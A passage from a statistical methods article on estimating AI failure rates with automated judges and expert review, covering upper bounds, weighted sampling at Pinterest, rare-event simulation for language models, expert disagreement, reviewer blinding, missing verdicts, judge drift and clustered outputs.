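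### Intervals and upper bounds

An exact interval avoids the false certainty of a zero standard error, but it is wide. Its upper limit is the highest failure rate at which finding so few failures would still have a 5% chance. With no failures in 250 reviews, this limit is almost the same as the one given by the rule of three. Finding one failure raises the limit from 114 missed failures to about 180, and finding two raises it to about 240.

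A Bayesian interval combines the reviews with prior beliefs about the failure rate. This can narrow the interval if the evaluator knows something useful, but when experts find no failures, the prior largely determines the interval. A prior equivalent to one imaginary failure and one imaginary acceptable output gives a 97.5% upper limit of about 139 missed failures. Halving both imaginary counts lowers the limit to about 95. An evaluator should therefore choose the prior before seeing the verdicts and report how much it affects the interval.

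Facebook has used Bayesian upper bounds to report how much content violates its rules. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) explains that for some rules, only 1 in 10,000 or even 1 in 100,000 items is a violation. People label about 1,000 items per rule per day, so many daily samples contain no violations. Their simpler method divides items into five to ten groups by classifier score, gives each group a weak prior, and pools labels from up to 30 days. For the rarest violations, the company reports the 97.5% upper bound instead of the estimate.

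One test used realistic simulated labels for a rule that 3 in 10,000 items broke. With 20,000 labels or fewer, the bootstrap's upper bounds were often too low, while the Bayesian upper bounds tended to be too high. With more labels, the Bayesian upper bounds fell below the true rate about 2.5% of the time, as intended. For a second rule, which 26 in 10,000 items broke, no method was accurate with 30,000 labels. The Bayesian methods needed about 50,000 and the bootstrap at least 100,000. A method that works for one kind of failure may therefore not work for another with the same number of labels.

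Reporting an upper bound also reverses the incentive that Webber describes, because reading fewer outputs now makes the result look worse. However, a bound is a poor measure of progress. If a developer reduced the missed failures from 95 to 10, an upper bound based on 250 reviews would still be at least 114.

### Daily measurement at Pinterest

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, runs a large system for measuring rare violations. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. An item's chance of selection in each draw is proportional to

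views × (risk score + ε)

where the risk score comes from an existing safety model and ε is a small constant. The constant keeps every viewed item's chance above zero, even if its score is close to zero. Items with no score get a typical one.

The system weights each sampled item by one over its selection probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased apart from a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. The risk score affects only which items the system checks, not whether they count as violations.

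The system can also use one daily sample for many breakdowns, much as researchers can use one subcohort for several studies. For each sampled item, it stores how many views came from each country, from search or the home page, and so on. To estimate the rate in one country, it keeps the same selection probabilities and counts only that country's views. This requires no new sampling or labeling, though a small country's estimate may rest on very few violations.

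Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000. They raised the risk score to different powers to vary how strongly it affected selection.

| Power of risk score | Violations in sample | Width of 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | 1.9 | |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.0 | 43% of the sample |
| 2 | | about 0.85 | 8% |
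| 4 | 20% | 2.9 | about 1% |

The interval widths are relative to those for a power of 1, which Pinterest uses. Sampling by views alone would need more than three times as many labels to match the precision of that setting. With a power of 4, the sample contains many more violations, but the estimate is less precise because a few items with low scores have very large weights. In another test, making the risk scores much less accurate widened the intervals by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

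These simulations used correct labels, but in the real system a language model does the labelling, taking the place of the expert reviewer. The sampling therefore guarantees an unbiased estimate of the result the language model would give if it labelled every item, but the accuracy of the final figure depends on how well people have checked the model. Before launching a measurement, Pinterest compares the model's labels with a gold set labelled by policy specialists. Afterwards, people check a random subsample of the daily items.

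Because violations are rare, false positives are again the main concern. If 0.1% of views go to violations, and the language model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, the measured prevalence will be 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure. Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected figure, but apply the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

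Checking that condition can require many human labels. For a measured prevalence of 0.1%, the threshold is a false-positive rate of 0.01%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below this would take about 30,000 randomly chosen acceptable items, checked by people, with no false positives. A gold set of a few hundred items is too small to show this. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how close its measurements come to this limit.

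### When sampling finds nothing

If a model fails once in a million answers, a set of 10,000 outputs has a 99% chance of containing no failures, in which case no method of choosing outputs for review can find one. Even if experts read all 10,000 and found no failures, they could only conclude that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate.

Having the judge score more outputs doesn't show how many failures it misses. If experts read 500 unflagged outputs and find no failures, up to 0.6% of the unflagged outputs could still be failures, whether the judge scored ten thousand outputs or a billion. Lowering that limit requires many more expert reviews or outside evidence about what the judge misses.

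Such rare failures can still matter. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that, with billions of messages a day, a one-in-a-million behaviour can occur thousands of times. Rare-event simulation tries to estimate the probability of such failures by steering the computation towards them and weighting the results to correct for the steering.

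One approach, importance sampling, changes the model so that it fails more often. The evaluator samples from the changed model and weights each output by

probability under the original model / probability under the changed model

just as a design weight corrects for oversampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a model less safe by altering its internal activations, and estimates probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Sampling the original model 500 times would have only about a 5% chance of producing even one such output.

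Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead adjusted the model's weights. They tested events as rare as one in a billion, mostly the appearance of a particular word or word fragment, because they could calculate those probabilities accurately in another way. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. But with 128 samples per estimate, the typical range containing 95% of estimates for the rarest events extended to about 16 times too high or too low.

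The main danger is that the changed model may learn only some of the ways to fail. Most estimates will then be too low, and occasionally an output with a huge weight will make an estimate far too high. An evaluator who reads only ten unflagged outputs has the same problem.

Liu, Didier and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They generate many answers at once and pause at intervals to copy the partial answers that look likely to fail and drop some of the others. They divide the weights among the copies so that the total stays the same, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if they misjudge which answers are likely to fail. But the gain can be small. In a test with a tiny story-writing model and an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, their best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

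The method did better when the definition of failure changed. After the definition of a toxic story was broadened, most versions could reuse the old samples and still give estimates within about 2% of the reference probability. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low.

A simulation can also fail to find any examples of a rare event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating how often random inputs make small models produce a particular next token. Methods that searched for inputs that produce the token often found none for the rarest tokens and estimated zero. Methods that used the model's internal activations avoided this but relied on approximations that could bias the result. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence,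 not as a safety certificate.

The simulations that generate whole answers estimate the chance of failure for only one fixed prompt, whereas an evaluator usually wants to know it across the many different prompts a deployed model receives. The evaluator also needs access to the model's internals or output probabilities. Since experts can't read every simulated answer, an automated rule or classifier labels the failures. If it misses a kind of bad advice, the estimated probability will omit that kind, however precise the simulation is.

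Experts could review a sample of the simulated answers, with each verdict weighted to account for both the simulation and the selection. This would correct the classifier's mistakes on average. But the simulation makes failures more common only if its steering signal points towards them, so failures the classifier doesn't recognise could be at least as rare among the simulated answers as in ordinary use.

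## When expert verdicts are wrong, missing or out of date

The estimators described so far recover the average verdict that experts would give if they read every output. Kim explicitly states the assumption that human ratings are the gold standard for something well defined. But experts disagree, share blind spots and skip outputs, and their verdicts go out of date when the judge, the model or its users change.

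Let qᵢ be the share of a large pool of equally qualified experts who would call output i a failure. A randomly chosen expert's verdict equals qᵢ on average, so random disagreement makes an estimate of the pool's average verdict noisier but doesn't bias it. Shared error is the gap between the pool's average verdict and the truth. It would remain even if every expert read every output, so no sampling design can remove it.

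When failures are rare, individual experts' mistakes can also shift the measured failure rate. Suppose each expert in the running example misses 10% of real failures and wrongly fails 1% of acceptable outputs. Experts who read everything would report 0.9 × 395 + 0.01 × 9,605 ≈ 452 failures, a rate of 4.5% instead of 3.95%. About 94 of their false alarms would be among the unflagged outputs, which contain only 95 real failures, so the judge's apparent sensitivity would fall from 76% to 60%. Taking the majority verdict of three experts on each output brings the rate back to about 3.9% if their mistakes are independent, but doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes.

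### How much experts disagree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a language model. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. After discussion, agreement with researchers outside the pair reached 68% for judgments made with strong confidence. It was between 42% and 59% for every other combination of confidence and discussion stage.

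The final benchmark keeps 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. If researchers are equally accurate and err independently, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect model would then match only about 87% of the labels, and a model that matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time.

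If an evaluator discards every output that experts disagree about, the estimated failure rate applies only to easy outputs.

Recordings of the discussions showed why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. In 23% they had different expectations about empirical questions, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. More readings would average out such differences but not settle them, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure and write it into the grading instructions.

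Agreement between raters varies widely by task. It is often measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), alpha was 0.73 for people rating models' behaviour in 50 scenarios, though the researchers had chosen the scenarios to include clear passes and clear failures. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), it was only 0.38 for 12 people with teaching experience rating educational videos.

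In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the average correlation between any two of 16 experts was 0.158. An automated judge agreed with the experts' average much better than the experts agreed with each other, but this comparison favors the judge because averaging 16 ratings removes much of the noise. At that pairwise correlation, a typical expert should have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15.

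### One output twice or two outputs once

Suppose experts read m outputs k times each, with a different expert for each reading. Let B be the variance of qᵢ between outputs, and W the average variance between experts' verdicts on the same output. Ignoring the finite-population correction, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

Var(θ̂) = B/m + W/(mk)

With a fixed number of readings, n = mk, this becomes

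Var(θ̂) = (kB + W)/n

which is smallest when k = 1. If all readings cost the same, experts should therefore read two outputs once instead of one output twice. The loss from repeat reading depends on the correlation between two experts' verdicts on the same output, ρ = B/(B + W). Reading each output k times multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.7, reading 250 outputs twice instead of 500 once raises the standard error in the running example from 0.87 to 1.14 percentage points.

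Repeat reading can pay if outputs themselves are expensive, for example because an agent has to work for hours to produce each one. If a new output costs c_o before anyone reads it and each reading costs c_r, two readings are better than one when

c_o/c_r > 2B/W

An output must cost at least 4.7 times as much as a reading when ρ = 0.7, but only 0.38 times as much when ρ = 0.158. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) gives an example of the same pattern in surveys. Researchers with $5,000 to spend should add one more measure and 400 respondents if their current measure is fairly reliable, or two more measures and 300 respondents if it is unreliable.

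In most two-phase studies the outputs already exist, so the evaluator should spend most of the budget on single readings. But a second expert should read a small random subset, perhaps 50 of the 500, because this is the only way to estimate ρ. R² for a single expert's verdict can't exceed ρ, because phase-one data can't predict which expert will read an output. If ρ is 0.158, even an ideal judge saves at most about 16% of expert reviews. A low R² may therefore be due to inconsistent experts rather than a bad judge.

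The formula assumes a large supply of experts. In practice a few experts often read everything, and some are stricter than others. Suppose the failure rates that different experts would report have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With five experts, this adds 1/√5 = 0.45 points of uncertainty about the wider pool's average, and raises the regression estimator's standard error from 0.64 to 0.78 points. More reading by the same five experts would not reduce this extra uncertainty.

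*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports an extreme case. Three people rated the emojis that language models had chosen for 290 sentences. Differences between the raters made up 22.1% of the variation in scores, while differences between the models made up only 0.7%. Leaving out one rater could move a model from first place to last. With three raters, adding more sentences would never make the scores reliable by the usual standard, but 27 raters would be enough with the existing 290 sentences. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also found that accounting for raters' habits across items increased the number of raters needed per item, from 40 to 100 in one dataset.

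The evaluator should also assign outputs to experts at random. If one expert grades all of model A's outputs and another grades all of model B's, a difference in the experts' strictness will look like a difference between the models.

### Mistakes that experts share

One video in the study by Dong and colleagues put DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The automated judge detected the error. If these experts had been correcting the judge's scores, they would have replaced a correct score with a wrong one, and their unanimity would have made the wrong score look certain.

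*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model errors on 3,957 questions with reliable answers, on subjects such as deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. The study selected tasks that models find difficult and used paid online raters rather than specialists. The majority verdict of three raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the raters were right only 36.7% of the time. Residual correction with verdicts like these would leave most of the model's mistakes in place, because a mistake that the reviewer shares produces no residual. However, the raters' errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the models' errors, compared with 0.60 between two different models, so people were a better check on a model than another model was.

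Finding errors that experts share requires something more accurate than their own verdicts. A panel with more time, more specialists or reference material could re-examine a random subsample of the outputs the experts have read. The evaluator can then add the weighted average of the panel's verdicts minus the experts' verdicts to the estimate, just as the experts' verdicts correct the judge's scores. This treats the panel's verdicts as the truth, so any errors the panel shares with the experts remain. Alternatively, the evaluator can mix in outputs with known answers to measure the experts' error rates, but must assume that those rates are the same for ordinary outputs.

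### Keeping the judge's score from reviewers

Reviewers who see the judge's score may adopt its mistakes. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), using a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. The workers labelled the themes in excerpts from conversations, such as people's reasons for getting vaccinated. Without help, the workers' majority labels covered 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap rose to 81–87%. Treating the assisted labels as the correct answers raised GPT-4's measured F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.47 to 0.79, though the model's labels had not changed. The workers were no faster with the suggestions, but most felt more confident.

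Wrong suggestions can mislead specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

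Overall accuracy can hide this effect. Shi and colleagues compared unassisted raters with raters who saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. With assistance, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions Sonnet got wrong but rose by 7.3 points on those it got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A second form of assistance, using Gemini, showed a similar pattern. The researchers caution that these comparisons were observational. But if assistance has this effect, it removes the disagreements that residual correction needs.

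In the running example, suppose that experts see the flag and accept the judge's verdict in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The average correction shrinks from −1.05 to −0.53 percentage points, so the difference estimator gives about 4.5% instead of 3.95%. This estimate is worse, but it looks better to the evaluator. Its standard error falls from 0.75 to 0.53 points because the residuals vary less, and the judge's apparent sensitivity rises from 76% to 89%.

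Reviewers should be blinded to information that could bias their verdicts. The reviewing software should hide the judge's score, its explanation, and the output's stratum and weight. It should also mix flagged and unflagged outputs in random order, since a batch of only flagged outputs would reveal that they were flagged. If reviewers are comparing models, they should not know which model wrote each output.

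The judge can still help experts after they have recorded a blind verdict. In a study by Dong and colleagues, experts scored blind, then saw the judge's scores with a warning that these could be wrong, and could revise their own. Agreement between the experts rose from an alpha of 0.38 to 0.50. Their scores also moved closer to the reference scores, though the researcher who set these references had seen the judge's comments too. The experts recognised 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted in the judge's scores. An evaluator can save both verdicts, use the blind one for the estimate, and investigate any revised verdict as a possible shared error. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests measuring the "rubber-stamp effect" by comparing verdicts from people who did and did not see a model's labels.

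### Verdicts that never arrive

Experts may run out of time, skip long outputs or be unable to decide. Etievant and Gail treat the same problem in medical studies, where a laboratory may have lost or used up a blood sample, as a third phase of sampling. People with complete data form the phase-three sample, and each person's weight is the product of two parts:

weight = 1/(chance of entering phase two) × 1/(chance of a complete measurement)

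The researcher sets the chance in the first part but usually has to estimate the one in the second.

Suppose the evaluator sends experts 250 flagged and 250 unflagged outputs, and they return verdicts on 240 of the flagged outputs and 200 of the unflagged ones. Each flagged output with a verdict now has a weight of 2 × 250/240 = 2.08, and each unflagged one has a weight of 38 × 250/200 = 47.5. The variance also has a third term to account for the random loss of verdicts.

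These weights are right only if verdicts are missing at random within each group. Suppose instead that experts skip 20% of acceptable unflagged outputs but 50% of unflagged failures, because dangerous advice is often hard to judge. The estimated number of unflagged failures then averages about 60 instead of 95, and the estimated failure rate averages 3.6% instead of 3.95%. The evaluator can't detect this error from the returned verdicts. The 60 missing verdicts represent 1,920 outputs. Without assumptions about those outputs, the evaluator could conclude only that the failure rate is between about 3.4%, if none of them fail, and 22.6%, if they all do, before allowing for sampling error.

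The evaluator can make the assumption more plausible by estimating the chance of a verdict separately for long and short outputs, for each topic or for each expert. Etievant and Gail's method allows these groups to differ from the phase-two strata. An augmented estimator also gives some protection if its predictions are good.

A follow-up sample is safer. The statisticians Hansen and Hurwitz proposed this in 1946 for people who don't answer surveys. Here the evaluator would draw, say, 20 of the 50 skipped unflagged outputs at random and give them to another expert with enough time to reach a verdict. Each would get a weight of 38 × 50/20 = 95. If all 20 come back with verdicts, the evaluator again knows every selection probability and no longer has to assume anything about why experts skipped outputs. The large weights make the estimate noisier, so it is better to prevent missing verdicts.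 Experts should be able to answer "cannot decide", so that the evaluator can distinguish difficult outputs from unread ones and report how common they are.

### When the judge, the model or the users change

A correction describes how one judge scores one set of outputs, and it can depend heavily on the judge. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort on 600 answers to difficult exam questions. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average but differed in leniency, the share of their errors in which they accepted a wrong answer. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and using a detailed prompt lowered it by 28.9.

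A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes 350 errors on 10,000 outputs. Suppose a new version is equally accurate, but the share of its errors that are misses rather than false alarms is 56.1 points higher. It then makes about 196 more misses and 196 fewer false alarms, which lowers the measured failure rate by 3.9 points. An evaluator who kept using the old correction would report that the model had become much safer.

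A new judge is the easiest change to handle, because the experts' verdicts on the old outputs are still valid. The evaluator can have the new judge score all the old outputs, including those experts have read, and calculate a new correction without new reviews. Rescoring a fixed set of outputs every week would reveal most unannounced changes to the judge.

A new model or a different group of users is harder to handle, because the outputs are new. If the mix of topics has changed but the failure rate within each topic hasn't, the evaluator can reweight the old verdicts. But a new model may fail in ways that the judge doesn't detect, and only new expert reviews can show this.

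Continual expert review of a small random sample of current outputs can detect such changes. The sample must include unflagged outputs to detect a rise in missed failures. The evaluator should first watch the average difference between expert verdicts and judge scores. If this has been stable for a long time and the residuals vary as much as in the running example, detecting a shift of 5 percentage points with 80% power takes about 92 random reviews, or about two weeks at 50 reviews a week. A shift of 2 points takes about 580 reviews, or nearly three months. Testing every week at the 5% level would raise two or three false alarms a year, so the evaluator should use a stricter threshold for each weekly test.

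The judge's scores can give a faster warning. In a week with 10,000 outputs, the share flagged has a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points, so a rise from 5% to 6% would be obvious. The rise would not show whether the model had become worse or the judge stricter, but it would be a good reason to order an extra wave of expert reviews. The experts' standards may drift too, so the evaluator can occasionally slip in an output they graded months ago.

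### Several outputs from one prompt or user

Outputs that answer the same prompt, or come from conversations with the same user, tend to succeed or fail together. Ten answers to one prompt therefore provide less information than one answer to each of ten prompts. If ρ is now the correlation between verdicts on two answers to the same prompt, reading k answers per sampled prompt multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, the same factor as for repeat reading. With 50 prompts, ten answers to each and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The standard error of an estimate from the 500 expert verdicts alone rises from 0.87 to 1.46 percentage points, and the 500 reviews provide about as much information as 179 independent ones.

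The ordinary formula for the standard error misses this because it treats every verdict as independent. A clustered standard error first adds up the deviations within each prompt, then squares the totals:

Var(θ̂) ≈ (1/n²) × Σ_g [Σ (Yᵢ − θ̂)]²

The outer sum runs over the prompts g, and the inner sum runs over the reviewed answers to each prompt. If the answers to a prompt fail together, their deviations have the same sign and add up to a large total. For a corrected estimate, each output's influence replaces Yᵢ − θ̂. If one user wrote several prompts, the cluster should be the user rather than the prompt.

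Whether clustering matters also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If experts read a simple random sample of 500 individual outputs, and the target is the failure rate among those same 10,000 outputs, the ordinary standard error is correct even if many outputs share a prompt, because the only randomness is in which outputs are drawn. But if the target is the model's behaviour on new prompts, the 10,000 outputs are a clustered sample too. With ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and again ρ = 0.2, the regression estimator's standard error is 0.72 percentage points instead of 0.67. More expert reviews can't reduce the part of that error that comes from having only 1,000 prompts.

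The bootstrap can also allow for clustering if it resamples whole clusters. Dong and colleagues resampled videos instead of individual scores because each video had scores on ten qualities. With only 12 videos, the resulting intervals may still be too narrow. Baig and colleagues resampled prompts for their agreement rates. They put the uncertainty in each model's score at roughly ±10 percentage points, which is what 92 independent comparisons would give. But the 92 comparisons reuse 50 proposals, some up to ten times, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.
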